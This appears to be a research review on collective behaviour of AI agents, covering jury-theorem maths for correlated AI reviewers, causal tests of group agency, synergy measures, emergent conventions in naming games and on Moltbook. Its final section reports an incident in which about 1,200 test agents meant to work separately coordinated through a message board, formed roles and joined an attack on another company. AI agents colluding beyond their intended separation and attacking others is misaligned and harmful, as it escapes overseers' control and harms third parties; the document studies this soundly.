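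If the voters are perfectly correlated copies, each right 70% of the time, their majority is also right 70% of the time, however many there are. When three independent voters agree, they are right about 93% of the time, but three perfect copies always agree, so their agreement adds no evidence. Even when voters are independent, a large panel's verdict can be less reliable than its size suggests. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) works through the case of 14 advisers who are each right 70% of the time. Their majority is right 93.8% of the time overall, but only 84.5% of the time when they split eight to six, which is no better than two advisers who agree.

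Instances of one model usually fall between independence and perfect correlation, because they sample their words partly at random and may see different things. According to *Odds Law* (2026), if the correlation between any two members' votes is γ, the share of correct votes among *n* members varies as much as it would among about *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)γ) independent members. At a correlation of 0.1, a thousand members are equivalent in this sense to about ten independent ones.

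The majority's accuracy also has a limit. Suppose a model is right 85% of the time on four-fifths of questions but only 10% of the time on the rest, where something in its training misleads it. Its average is still 70%. Three copies that err independently within each kind of question would reach about 76%, but adding more copies could never raise accuracy above 80%, because it would also make the majority more likely to be wrong on the misleading questions.

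Different inputs can help a group even if its members all use the same model. In *Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* (2026), three classifiers built on one model, each given different examples or context, identified speakers in recordings of city council meetings. Between 24% and 30% of each classifier's errors were unique to it. The majority vote was right 87.7% of the time, more often than any of the three alone.

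Conversely, using many judges doesn't guarantee much independence. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that a panel of nine judges was worth only two independent votes. The test used 1,000 items and simulated how the panel would have voted if the judges had erred separately, allowing for some items being hard for everyone. The real majority did worse than the simulated one, and the gap measures the errors that the judges share for reasons other than item difficulty. By the formula above, nine judges would be worth two if their votes had a correlation of about 0.44.

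These numbers also affect the choice between voting on the premises and voting on the conclusion. Suppose three independent reviewers are each right 70% of the time about *p* and, separately, about *q*. If the change is secure and works, the premise-driven approach accepts it 61% of the time, and a vote on the conclusion accepts it 49% of the time. If it is secure but doesn't work, the premise-driven approach wrongly accepts it 17% of the time, and a vote on the conclusion does so 11% of the time. A company more worried about bad code than delay might sensibly vote on the conclusion. Shared errors can also change how many votes a committee should require before it accepts something, according to *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026), which fitted a model to the votes of 28 language models on four tasks.

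### Whether varied groups do better

In *The Future of AI is Many, Not One*, Singer and Garzino Demo (2026) argue that deep discoveries will come from diverse teams of AI agents rather than from one superintelligent model. They rely partly on Hong and Page's (2004) result that diverse problem-solvers can be expected to beat a group of experts on sufficiently difficult problems. The idea is that solvers with different methods get stuck in different places, so one can carry on where another stopped.

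Singer and Garzino Demo distinguish three sources of diversity. A team can sample one model's answers more randomly, prompt it to take on different perspectives, or use models with different training data or architectures. They expect errors to be least correlated in the last case. They doubt that a model told to criticise itself provides an independent check, since the critic has the same gaps in its training. Oddly, they are much more optimistic about prompting one model to reason as an economist and then as a political theorist, though both would have the same gaps too. The council-meeting classifiers suggest that this kind of variety helps somewhat, but most of their errors still overlapped.

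The jury calculation supports Singer and Garzino Demo only if the varied members are also accurate. Three independent reviewers who are each right 60% of the time are right 64.8% of the time by majority vote, which is worse than a single reviewer at 70%. To match that reviewer, each of the three would need to be right about 64% of the time. A company that replaces two copies of its best model with two weaker models for variety could easily get less accurate judgments. Even models from different makers may make the same mistakes.

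I'd expect, as Hong and Page's result suggests, that variety helps more in a search than in a vote.

If three independent agents each have a 70% chance of finding a solution, there is a 97.3% chance that at least one of them will, and that is enough if the others can recognise a good solution. Singer and Garzino Demo's best example is of this kind. For decades most researchers blamed stomach ulcers on excess acid, and a vote among them would have confirmed the mistake. It helped that a few people kept working on the bacterial explanation until they had decisive evidence. The enzyme search, on the other hand, succeeded with copies of one model looking at different stretches of DNA.

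Singer and Garzino Demo also think that AI teams avoid most of the friction that makes diversity difficult for human teams. This seems too optimistic given the hidden-profile experiments, in which groups of agents did far worse than single agents who had all the facts. Members who disagree in more ways are also more likely to produce crossed majorities like those in the table, a problem the jury theorem leaves out. A company that wants the accuracy of a varied panel therefore also needs a procedure for keeping its judgments consistent. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) favours examining the agents' reasoning over counting their answers, which would at least reveal that B and C reject the change for different reasons.

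### Whether the group agent is a fiction

Some philosophers of action hold that only individuals act, and that talk of group agents is a manner of speaking. Spiegel (2026), in *The Intentional Synchronization of Individuals*, defends such a view using Michael Tomasello's research on the evolution of cooperation. People who run to the same shelter in a storm each have their own goal, whereas people who hunt an antelope together have a common goal, and each knows their own role and the others'. Large societies extend this cooperation through norms that strangers can take for granted. Spiegel argues that all of this is individuals synchronising with one another, and that explaining it requires no further agent.

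On this view, the impossibility theorem shows only that certain ways of combining judgments fail. One could conclude that the members have not formed a group view, or relax the conditions until they do. Spiegel argues that concluding the group has a mind of its own assumes what List and Pettit set out to prove. He grants that it's often simpler to talk about a group than about all its members, but compares this to thermodynamics, which is simpler than the statistics of particles and reduces entirely to those statistics.

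In *Group Agency*, List and Pettit argued that someone who looks only at individuals will miss patterns in what the group does, and so will be worse at dealing with it. They compared this to trying to understand a person by following the neurons. Spiegel objects that we have separate reasons to believe in people's minds and none to believe in a group's. This is a fair objection to the comparison with the brain, but the comparison with thermodynamics doesn't help Spiegel much, because physicists can explain temperature by the motion of particles without concluding that temperature is a fiction. Pettit (2023) still counts the bodies that govern societies and represent them abroad as group agents, and sets out five elements of group agency, beginning with purposiveness.

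Moen (2023), in *Groups as fictional agents*, also challenges List and Pettit's realism. In another paper, Moen argues that they underestimate how strategically members behave, so treating the group as an agent doesn't help predict what it will do. In the example of the three reviewers, B thinks the change is secure but wants the company to reject it. Under the premise-driven approach, B can get its way by voting against *p*, which then has only A's support. An observer who knew what B wanted would predict this decision correctly, but one who expected the company to follow its reviewers' real views on the premises would not.

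How serious this is for AI reviewers depends on their training and instructions. A reviewer that aims only to answer its own question correctly has no reason to misreport, and the company can ask about security without revealing what depends on the answer. A reviewer trained to secure a particular outcome may have a reason to misreport.

List and Pettit's argument about missed patterns is also weaker for a small panel than for a corporation. Anyone with the three reviewers' votes and the company's rule can easily work out the verdict, so treating the panel as an agent saves no effort. If a collective has hundreds of instances, a long record and a procedure that keeps revising earlier decisions, tracking every member might be hopeless even though the whole behaves fairly predictably. Whether a particular collective is like that is partly an empirical question, which researchers can test by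 intervening on its members.

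## How to test whether a group of agents acts as one

If ten shops on a street all raise their prices in the same week, they may be colluding, or their rents may all have gone up. An observer could learn more by lowering one shop's costs. A shop that decides for itself would probably cut its own price to win customers from the others, while a cartel would choose the ten prices that earn the most combined profit.

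In *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) turn this idea into a mathematical test. They count a group as a collective agent if an observer can correctly predict its behaviour by treating it as one rational agent with a goal, even after someone intervenes on its members. The test applies Dennett's intentional stance to groups and adds a precise standard of success. It is less demanding than List and Pettit's account because it considers only behaviour and doesn't require anything like a judgment inside the group.

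### Two models of the same group

The test compares two causal models. A causal model describes how each variable depends on others, so an observer can predict what would happen if someone changed one of them. The detailed model includes every member of the group, each with their own goals and options, and the simple model replaces them all with one agent. For a country that votes on how much to pollute, the detailed model might contain a thousand citizens, while the simple model would contain only "the country".

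The observer needs two translations between the models. The function τ converts detailed outcomes into simple ones, for example a thousand votes into one level of pollution. The function ω converts interventions, for example a tax on 200 citizens into a weaker national preference for pollution. In slightly simplified notation, the simple model passes if

P_detailed(τ(V) | do y) = P_simple(V′ | do ω(y))

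for every intervention y that ω can translate, where V stands for the variables of the detailed model and V′ for those of the simple one. To get the left side, one intervenes on the members, lets them all react and summarises the result. To get the right side, one summarises the intervention first and lets the single agent react. Both routes must give the same probabilities. Doing nothing counts as an intervention, so the models must also agree when nobody interferes. If one model allows several stable outcomes, the other must allow the same ones.

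### What counts as a goal

The simple model also needs a definition of rationality for its agent. Jørgensen and colleagues mainly use *best response*, which means that the agent picks a strategy with the highest expected utility, given everything else in the model. Utility is a number for how well an outcome serves the agent's goal.

This definition is far too broad by itself. If an object's utility is 5 whatever happens, all its strategies are equally good, so anything it does is a best response. A rock therefore counts as a rational agent, but this description fits anything the rock might do and so predicts nothing.

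Jørgensen and colleagues therefore define a *non-trivial* agent as one whose rule for turning inputs into actions differs between at least two environments. A thermostat that turns on the heater below 20° keeps the same rule even if someone rewires the heater to cool the room, so it is at most a trivial agent. A person in the room would soon start using the switch the other way round, and so can be a non-trivial agent.

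The condition excludes rocks and thermostats, but it doesn't fully solve the problem of constant goals. A program that pointlessly changed its rule whenever its surroundings changed would satisfy the condition, and with a constant utility it would still count as rational. The label "agent" is informative only if the observer also names a goal that some available strategies would serve badly.

### An actor and a critic

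The paper's clearest example of a collective agent is an *actor-critic* system, a common design for AI trained by reward. It has only two parts, an actor that chooses actions and a critic that predicts how much reward each action will bring. The actor's utility is the reward that the critic predicts, and the critic loses utility when its predictions are wrong. Neither part maximises the true reward, and the critic would lose no utility if every action brought very little reward, as long as it had predicted this correctly.

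Suppose action 0 leads to a good state 20% of the time and action 1 does so 90% of the time. The good state brings a reward with probability 0.7 and the bad state with probability 0.1. An accurate critic predicts 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.22 for action 0 and 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.64 for action 1, so the actor chooses action 1. If someone then swaps the two states' reward probabilities, the critic's predictions become 0.58 and 0.16, and the actor switches to action 0. A single agent that wanted the true reward would also have chosen action 1 before the swap and action 0 after it, and Jørgensen and colleagues prove that this match holds for any probabilities.

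Kenton and colleagues proposed the single-agent description in 2023 but gave no argument that it was valid. The description matters for safety because a standard incentive check on the actor and the critic separately suggests that neither has a reason to influence the state of the world, although the system as a whole clearly does.

The simple model leaves out the critic, however, so it can't predict what happens when someone intervenes on the critic. If someone froze the critic's predictions before swapping the rewards, the actor would keep choosing action 1. The actor and critic therefore act as one agent as long as nobody interferes with how they interact.

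### When members do not add up to an agent

Two agents can share a goal and still not act as one. Suppose two programs each choose 0 or 1, and both receive 2 points if they both choose 1, 1 point if they both choose 0, and nothing if they differ. If both choose 0, neither gains by switching alone, so they can get stuck there. A single agent in charge of both choices would always pick 1 for both. The detailed model, with two agents, therefore has two stable outcomes, while the simple model, with one agent, has only one, so the pair fails the test. The pair would pass if each program assumed that the other would adapt to its choice, since both would then choose 1. Whether the two form a collective agent thus depends on how they reason about each other as well as on their goals.

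Jørgensen and colleagues also prove a result, Proposition 16, that rules out collective agency in some cases. It has three conditions:

- The simple model passes the test, and for every intervention on it there is an intervention on the members that has that effect.
- The translation of whatever the supposed agent responds to loses no information.
- Each member follows a fixed rule, which stays the same however the rest of the system changes.

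The group is then not a non-trivial agent. The proof uses interventions in the detailed model to produce any two settings of the group's surroundings. The members respond to their inputs by the same rules in both settings. Because the translation keeps different inputs distinct, the group's rule is also the same in both, so it never changes from one setting to another.

The condition about lost information keeps observers from concluding that a group's rule has changed when only its inputs have. Suppose a panel of reviewers accepts all short changes to a program and rejects all long ones. An observer who didn't record the length of each change would think the panel had become more lenient whenever programmers sent in more short ones.

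The proposition could help a designer keep a group of AI systems from becoming an agent. But it covers only groups whose members follow fixed rules, and capable AI systems are useful largely because they adapt. Jørgensen and colleagues present it as a first example of such a theorem and say a more complete theory is still needed.

### Five countries and a thousand citizens

Exact agreement between the models is too much to expect of most real groups, so Jørgensen and colleagues also tried an approximate version of the test. They simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens in total. Each citizen gains from their own country's pollution up to a point and loses from the world's total, with utility

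*aq* − *bq*² − *dQ*²,

where *q* is the country's pollution, *Q* is the world's, and *a*, *b* and *d* differ from citizen to citizen. The interventions lowered *a* for individual citizens, as a tax or a campaign might. The simple model treated each country as one agent with a utility of the same form. A neural network learned from 1,000 interventions how changes to the citizens translate into changes to their country's goal, and the researchers tested its predictions on 500 new ones. The baseline always predicted the pollution that would occur without any intervention.

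| Voting rule | Error, baseline | Error, countries as agents | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vickrey-Clarke-Groves | 1.254 | 0.062 | −95.0% |
| Median | 1.248 | 0.142 | −88.6% |
| Random dictator | 4.645 | 5.077 | +9.3% |

Under Vickrey-Clarke-Groves voting, citizens report their preferences, payments give them an incentive to be honest, and the country chooses the level with the highest total utility. The sum of utilities of the form above has the same form, so each country is exactly the kind of agent in the simple model. The remaining 5% of the error must therefore come from the neural network's imperfect estimates, not from any disunity in the countries.

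Median voting, in which the country adopts the middle vote, has no such guarantee. Treating the countries as agents still worked nearly as well, which is the more informative result. Under the random dictator rule, each country follows the wishes of one citizen chosen at random, so even an observer who knew all about the taxes could not tell whose wishes would count.

Prediction error lets us describe collective agency as a matter of degree, since a group can be more or less predictable as a single agent. But the 88.6% figure for a country with median voting depends on the baseline, the interventions and the form of goal, so it isn't an absolute measure of the country's agency. The citizens' preferences also came from the same fairly narrow ranges in every country, and a sharply divided electorate might be harder to treat as one agent.

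The simulation contained no language models. Jørgensen and colleagues only suggest applications to them, such as checking whether AI systems that are supposed to argue against each other in front of a judge have started to pursue a common goal.

### Interventions on language models

Other researchers have intervened on groups of language-model agents, though to study coordination rather than collective agency. In *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents*, Abrahamsson, Waseem and colleagues (2026) gave four agents short arithmetic tasks and a shared store for notes. Two of the agents each had half of one calculation. For example, one could work out that the digits of 861298 add up to 34, the other that those of 659838 add up to 39, and both had to submit the product, 1,326. The prompts described the store as each agent's own workspace and never mentioned other agents.

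In fact the agents shared the store, and both members of the pair answered correctly in 49 of 50 runs. In a second version of the experiment, built independently by another researcher, they did so in 47 of 50. When each agent instead had a private store that looked the same, the pair failed in all 50 runs of both versions. Removing one sentence from the prompt, which told agents to check the workspace again before submitting, also reduced the number of runs in which any agent read another's entry from 50 to 1 for the model gpt-6-astra in both versions.

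These interventions show how the agents coordinated, but not whether the pair was one agent. Two separate agents that each wanted the right answer would also have used any helpful number they found. Distinguishing the two cases would require an intervention whose expected result differs between them. For example, researchers could penalize an agent for writing down a number that only the other one needs. A purely self-interested agent would stop writing it down, while a single agent controlling both would continue as long as the joint answer was worth more than the penalty.

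### Measuring what a group knows only together

Another way to look for unity in a group is to measure *synergy*, the information that its members carry only in combination. Suppose that two people each toss a coin and the question is whether the coins match. Either coin alone gives no information about this, but together they settle it, so they carry one bit of synergistic information. Information that both people have is *redundant*, and information that only one has is *unique*. For two sources X₁ and X₂ and a target Y, the total divides into four parts:

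I(X₁, X₂; Y) = redundant + unique to X₁ + unique to X₂ + synergistic.

The members of a group may not use the synergy in their information. Li and colleagues gave groups of language models a refuge problem in which information about the river and the dam ruled out the bridge only when combined, and the groups often failed to combine it.

Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, looked for synergy in the behavior of groups. Ten GPT-4.1 agents each guessed a number, and the guesses had to add up to a hidden target. The agents could not communicate, did not know the size of the group, and learned after each round only whether the total was too high or too low. If they all react the same way, the total swings back and forth past the target, so it helps if they behave differently from one another. Riedl ran 200 groups in each of three conditions: plain instructions,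 instructions that gave each agent a personality and background, and those same personality instructions plus advice to think about what the other agents might do.

One of Riedl's measures calculates how well the group's current error predicts its next error, then subtracts the sum of how well each member's guess predicts it. A positive score is a sign of synergy. After a correction for bias, scores were typically above zero in all three conditions, with p-values of 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁶ for the plain groups, 6.6 × 10⁻⁷ for groups with personalities and 0.02 for groups with both personalities and the advice. In another test of the same measure, only about 3.5% of individual groups had a p-value below 0.05, no more than expected by chance. The results are therefore evidence of a tendency across hundreds of groups, but the measure could not reliably identify a particular group as synergistic.

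The statistical evidence for synergy on this measure was strongest in the plain groups, which were not the best coordinated. The combined guesses of three members carried significant information about the group's next error only in the groups with the advice (p = 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁴). Even there, the guesses of three members predicted that error no better than those of the best two of them. Riedl concludes that these groups were stable because the agents aligned with a common signal, which is a form of redundancy. Success rates did not differ significantly between the conditions. Neither synergy nor redundancy predicted success by itself, but the combination did (β = 0.24, p = 0.014), presumably because a group needs members who aim at the same thing and contribute to it in different ways.

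Three of the four other models Riedl tried gave similar results, while the smallest, Llama 3.1 8B, largely failed to stop swinging back and forth. These results all come from one game, and Riedl warns against taking synergy as a sign of sophisticated cognition.

*High Volatility and Action Bias Distinguish LLMs from Humans in Group Coordination* (Maini, Goldstone and Tiganj, 2026) compared language models with people in the same game, using 18 sessions with 2 to 17 players each. In half of the games, the players also learned how far off the total was. A single agent controlling all the guesses would then win by the second round, because if the total was 25 too high, it could subtract 25. Groups of two or three people needed 4.3 rounds on average and the best language models needed 5.0, so neither acted as one by this standard.

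The human and language-model groups also fell short in different ways. People corrected too little and the models too much, with average slopes of −0.77 and −1.39, where −1 is a perfect correction. People got faster over successive games, while the models mostly didn't. In the largest human groups, 19% of players kept the same guess throughout a game with numerical feedback. This informal division of labour helped by leaving fewer people to coordinate, and no language model adopted it in any condition. The models did better than people in some settings, such as small groups given only "too high" or "too low" as feedback, and newer models may behave differently.

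### Why synergy is not enough

In *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, Riedl and Rosas (2026) argue that researchers should call a group's behaviour emergent only if it carries synergistic information about the outcomes that matter for the task. This standard would rule out some vague claims that a whole is greater than the sum of its parts. But as a test of whether a group acts as one, it would produce too many false positives and false negatives.

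A test based on synergy would count too many groups as single agents, because synergy is common. Liardi, Rosas and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Dark Matter*, prove that as random systems grow, synergy on average increasingly outweighs redundancy. They needed more than a thousand random draws to find one system of eight normally distributed variables in which redundancy was greater. Real systems aren't random, and nobody yet knows how far the result applies to them, but a large group could easily show synergy without having any purpose. Synergy also occurs within single models. *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning* (2026) locates it in the middle layers of several language models, with more redundancy in the early and late layers. An observer therefore can't tell from synergy whether the agent is the group, one of its members or something smaller.

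Requiring synergy would exclude too much because, as Riedl and Rosas note, perfectly synchronised copies provide only redundant information. A hundred copies of a model that always moved together towards the same goal would have no synergy, yet they might well pass the causal test. Riedl and Rosas see the two approaches as complementary. Causal models help to identify the group-level variables, and the information measures show what kind of dependence lies behind them. Neither approach alone determines which parts to measure or over what period.

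### Whether agency depends on the observer

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that choices like these are unavoidable. They take an agent to be something that has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts what it does to its inputs. They argue that each of these conditions depends on a prior choice by the observer. The boundary of a person feeling their way with a stick might include the stick or leave it out. A broken thermostat that always sets a room to 20° could count as having that goal, unless the observer has some principle for dismissing such goals. Together these choices make up a *reference frame*, and they conclude that something is an agent only relative to such a frame.

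In the random dictator example, an observer who knew only the taxes could not usefully treat the countries as agents. An observer who also knew which citizen had been drawn in each country could treat that country as an agent with the citizen's goal and predict its pollution exactly. Only the choice of variables differs between the two cases.

The requirement to adapt raises a similar problem for language models. Abel and colleagues point out that a rule from inputs to actions can look adaptive or fixed, depending on whether one watches the actions or the rule. Proposition 16 is about the rule, and an instance with frozen weights arguably follows one fixed rule for turning text into more text. If an observer counts everything the instances read as input, and the other conditions hold, the proposition implies that a group of them is not a non-trivial agent, however well it responds to new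 information. An observer who counts what the instances read about their situation as a change in their strategy could reach the opposite conclusion.

If Abel and colleagues are right, most of the causal test still holds. Once an observer has chosen the variables, translations, interventions and standard of rationality, it is a matter of fact whether the two sides of the equation agree. But the test can't show that a group is an agent regardless of those choices. Speed is similar, since it depends on the frame of reference but is a matter of fact once the frame is chosen.

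Abel and colleagues call the choice of frame arbitrary, which seems too strong. They suggest that an observer might choose frames by how well they predict, and the simulation shows that some predict far better than others. They also admit that they have no formal proof. Enactivists could also object that Abel and colleagues let the observer draw the agent's boundary. The four-part definition comes largely from an enactivist paper, and in enactivism, as Fourie describes it, an agent has to draw its own boundary. Abel and colleagues may therefore have shown only that their revised definition depends on the observer.

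### Whether agency is a property at all

In *Agents without Agency*, Timaite and Castelle (2025) reject the search for agency inside a system. Drawing on sociology and linguistic anthropology, they argue that agency is a status that people give to one another and sometimes to things. In Samoan, for example, the grammar of a sentence can indicate whether the speaker regards someone as the agent of what happened. On this view, it makes no sense to say that one system has more agency than another. Researchers should instead ask when people begin to treat an AI system as an agent and hold it accountable, a process that the sociologist Fabian Anicker and colleagues call the social licensing of agency. In one of Anicker's studies, some people who talked with a chatbot came to see it as an agent and others did not.

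Someone who accepted this would have to rename the causal test and stop talking of degrees, but could keep the predictions. The equation would still show that taxes on citizens change a country's pollution much as they would if the country had a single goal. Jørgensen and colleagues could give up the word "agency", since they don't claim to capture everything that philosophers mean by it.

A group's behavior matters as well as people's attitudes toward it. If a group of pricing programs responds to every change in costs as a cartel would, customers pay more whether or not anyone regards the group as an agent. To predict what the programs will do next, a regulator needs to study how they respond rather than survey public opinion.

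Timaite and Castelle are more persuasive when they warn that companies have a motive to describe their products as agents, because doing so can shift accountability away from the people who built them. A company might cite a positive result on the causal test to claim that the group acted on its own. But someone chose the group's members, their goals and how their decisions combine. In the simulation, the voting rule alone determined whether an observer could predict a country's behavior by treating it as an agent.

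## How interacting agents form lasting rules and roles

In the five-country simulation, the researchers chose each country's voting rule, but a group can also settle on a rule that nobody chose for it. No authority decided that English speakers would call the animal a "dog", and the word is useful only because people expect each other to use it. A *convention* in this sense is one of several equally good ways of doing something, which people follow because they expect others to follow it.

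### A convention from chance meetings

Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, had language models play the *naming game*, which researchers had already used with people. The standard group had 24 agents, all instances of the same model, and repeated these steps:

1. A program picks two agents at random.
2. Each agent chooses one of ten letters without seeing the other's choice.
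3. If the letters match, both agents gain 100 points. If not, both lose 50.
4. Each agent sees the other's letter and remembers the result, along with those of its four previous games.

Each agent had instructions to maximise its own score in a game between two players. The prompt never mentioned a group, so no agent had any reason to aim for general agreement.

If agents chose at random, only one in ten first meetings would produce a match. Yet with three of the four models, every agent in the group was using the same letter by the 15th round. The oldest model, Llama 2, took longer. Groups of 200 agents needed about as many rounds as groups of 24, and groups that chose among 26 letters also reached agreement.

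A simplified version of the game with two letters shows how this can happen. Suppose every agent picks the letter that most of its last five partners used. If 60% of a large group currently uses F, the chance that at least three of five random partners used F is about 68%, so F's share grows to 68%. Repeating the calculation gives 81%, then 95%. If the group is evenly split, chance eventually gives one letter a small lead, which then grows in the same way.

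### A bias that first choices do not reveal

Each model's groups settled on some letters more often than others, although the letters are interchangeable. This happened even when single agents with no memory of earlier games showed no significant preference.

Ashery and colleagues traced a bias toward M in Llama 3.1 when agents could choose only the letters Q and M. Agents nearly always repeated their letter after a match and switched after a mismatch. The bias appeared in the third game, where an agent that had played M and then Q without matching either time chose M 84.8% of the time. An agent that had played Q and then M without matching chose Q only 45.1% of the time. Across the eight most likely histories, agents chose M 56.3% of the time on average, and further games could turn this lead into agreement on M.

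A follow-up by the same group suggests that Ashery went too far in saying, in City St George's announcement *Groups AI agents spontaneously form own social norms without human help*, that what the agents do together "can't be reduced to what they do alone". In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) recorded how single instances respond to every possible memory, then simulated groups from those records. The simulations closely matched groups of real language-model agents. The groups' bias was therefore present in the individual agents, but only in how they responded to particular histories, so a test of their first choices would miss it.

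Flint and colleagues tested eleven pairs of words on four models and found that interaction could amplify, create or reverse a preference. Single instances of all four models had similar preferences between "her" and "his", but groups of two of the models settled on "her" and groups of the other two on "his". A single instance of Llama preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more favoured "gay". Larger groups were also more predictable, and above a certain size (from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words), every group that reached agreement chose the same word. Testing a few instances together could therefore mislead a company about how thousands will behave.

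### How many agents it takes to change a convention

Ashery and colleagues also tested how firmly a convention holds. They started with groups in which every agent remembered only one letter, then introduced committed agents that always used the other. In similar experiments with people, a committed minority of about 25% was enough to change the convention. For the language models, the share needed ranged from 2% (one agent in a group of 48) to 67%, depending on the model and the letter.

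Overturning a letter that the model's groups favoured took more committed agents than overturning the alternative. Llama 3.1 groups that started with the less favoured letter abandoned it even without committed agents. An operator who relied on the figure for human groups could badly misjudge how many compromised agents a system can tolerate.

### Whether the agents had read about the game

In *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, Barrie and Törnberg (2025) object that the models may just be repeating what they learned in training. When they described the game to 14 models, most recognised it as a coordination game and said a player should repeat a successful choice. Many also predicted that play would settle on one choice. Barrie and Törnberg add that the simulation's memory rule makes a successful letter likely to recur, so its repetition is trivial.

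*Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2025) gives the original researchers' response. When they asked models whether the game involved one opponent or a whole population, the models always answered one opponent. Simply repeating the first successful choice would also prevent general agreement. If agents A and B match on the letter F while C and D match on J, and all four keep choosing the same letter, the group never agrees. Knowledge of the game also doesn't easily explain why Llama 3.1 groups abandon one arbitrary letter for another.

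The reply makes a good case that the models were not reproducing a known outcome. It doesn't rule out that they learned how to coordinate from text, and they probably did. That is a serious problem for anyone using the experiment to study how human conventions began. It matters much less to someone who runs thousands of agents, because the agents coordinate wherever they learned to do it.

Agents can also reach agreement without being rewarded for it, as in an experiment by Giordano De Marzo and colleagues described in ScienceAlert's *1000 AI agents started agreeing without anyone telling them to*. The agents had no memory. One at a time, each saw which of two meaningless options the others had chosen, then chose again. Most models tended to follow the majority, but the largest group likely to reach agreement ranged from about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B to 1,000 or more for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.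 These are older models, but the more capable models tested generally reached agreement in larger groups.

### Moltbook

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026, let researchers look for conventions outside the laboratory. As on Reddit, agents post in topical forums, comment and vote, but people are only supposed to watch. Within days, agents had apparently founded a religion called Crustafarianism and written manifestos against humanity.

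People were probably behind most of these episodes. The agents' software wakes them at regular intervals, so Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, treated steady gaps between posts as a sign of autonomy and erratic gaps as a sign that someone was prompting the agent. Of 9,838 accounts with enough posts to classify, 15.3% looked autonomous and 54.8% looked human-influenced. None of the six viral episodes Li examined began with a clearly autonomous agent. The percentages are rough, since an agent that wakes every four hours but posts only when it finds something interesting would also look erratic. But security researchers had separately found that about 17,000 human accounts ran the 1.5 million agents Moltbook then claimed, and that people could post as any agent.

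Studies of Moltbook's more ordinary activity disagree about whether agents formed norms. Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026) report in *MoltNet* that the agents did. The researchers grouped similar posts in 189 forums and used a language model to judge whether each group followed a clear norm. In 130 of the forums, at least one group did. They also studied a flood of automated posts about a token called mbc-20, which made up 96% of all posts on the site on 9 February. In forums not devoted to such tokens, 305 of the 886 posts that discussed the flood complained about it.

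*Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) found almost no influence on individual agents. Agents did not appear to learn from votes. Their next posts moved closer to their earlier high-scoring posts and away from their low-scoring ones no more than when the researchers shuffled the scores at random. Commenting on a post didn't make an agent's later posts more similar to it either. The most influential agents changed from day to day, and when the researchers asked on the platform who was influential, the agents reached no consensus.

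Feng and colleagues report that 71% of the agents they could test strayed further from their self-descriptions after their most popular post, but popularity may not have been the cause, because agents also strayed as time passed. The complaints about mbc-20 are better evidence that agents recognised a norm, though not that anyone obeyed it. *Do Agents Repair When Challenged -- or Just Reply?* (2026) found that agents returned to the discussion after only 1.2% of challenges from other agents, and a community can't easily enforce its norms on members who never read the complaints.

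A longer study, *Attraction, Not Adaptation* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026), helps to explain how forums could have norms even though their members hardly influenced one another. It analysed 42 forums over 100 days and found that their vocabularies grew apart, with a standard measure of the difference rising by 34%. Yet long-standing members did not become more alike. Newcomers tended to join forums that already matched their style, and agents that fitted in stayed active longer. Forums could therefore come to sound different without any member changing how it writes. The pattern was not universal, since posts became significantly more alike in 12 forums and significantly less alike in eight.

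Many of the rules that did change behaviour came from Moltbook itself. Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026), in *Form Without Function*, explain that agents fetched a checklist from the platform every 30 minutes and carried it out. New hard limits, such as a cap on how often agents could post, changed behaviour at once. Agents ignored advice to upvote good posts until the platform made upvoting a step in the checklist. People had designed these rules in advance, so they were not conventions that arose among the agents.

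The naming game rewarded its agents for matching and gave them a record of recent games. Moltbook's agents gained nothing by agreeing and, according to Zerhoudi and colleagues, had no persistent memory across sessions. They could still respond to what they read during a session. Feng and colleagues found that 13.7% of comments were hostile when the original post was hostile, compared with 3.6% otherwise. *Got a Secret?* (2026) similarly concludes that reading other agents' posts can influence an agent that has not adopted the community's norms. Such influence may end with the session, and a rule needs some way to persist between sessions if it is to last.

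Lee, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies*, argue that no true AI society exists yet. They would require autonomy, shared rules, agents with their own objectives, and a large population that keeps interacting. A team that exists only to serve one goal, like the one in the enzyme search, would not qualify. They also consider the naming game too simple, because its agents are nearly identical and have little to disagree about.

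### Order among agents meant to work apart

In the summer of 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI test agents that were meant to work separately exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through a message board. Many later joined an attack on another company. *The Hermon Moment* (Grinbaum, 2026) examines the social order that formed among the agents, drawing on an investigation by METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations.

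The agents developed ways to identify themselves, claim shared resources and avoid interfering with one another, using markers such as HOLD, STOP, VETO and "owner". Some became coordinators or recruiters. One early organiser passed its accumulated work to another agent, which assigned tasks to many others, and those agents often delegated further. When individual coordinators disappeared, other agents took over their projects. These rules and roles are much more elaborate than those in the naming game, where every agent has the same role and the only rule concerns which letter to choose.

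Grinbaum calls the process *self-transcendence*. Agents create an order through their interactions, and that order constrains them as if it came from outside. Similarly, a queue exists only because people line up, but someone who arrives later finds it already there and has to go to the back. On the message board, an agent might use HOLD to ask others to pause, and others might copy the marker. A later agent would then find HOLD in general use and treat it as a reason to wait.

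In his most striking example, an agent promised to take part in an experiment that might end its own run but would produce information for others. Its written reasoning included the words "We should obey collective". It then tried to delay, but decided to honour its commitment after another agent reminded it. The agents had made the commitment themselves, yet it now counted against what this agent was inclined to do.

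Grinbaum calls the resulting entity "the Board", to distinguish it from the message board that the agents used. He gives four reasons to treat it as a social entity in its own right:

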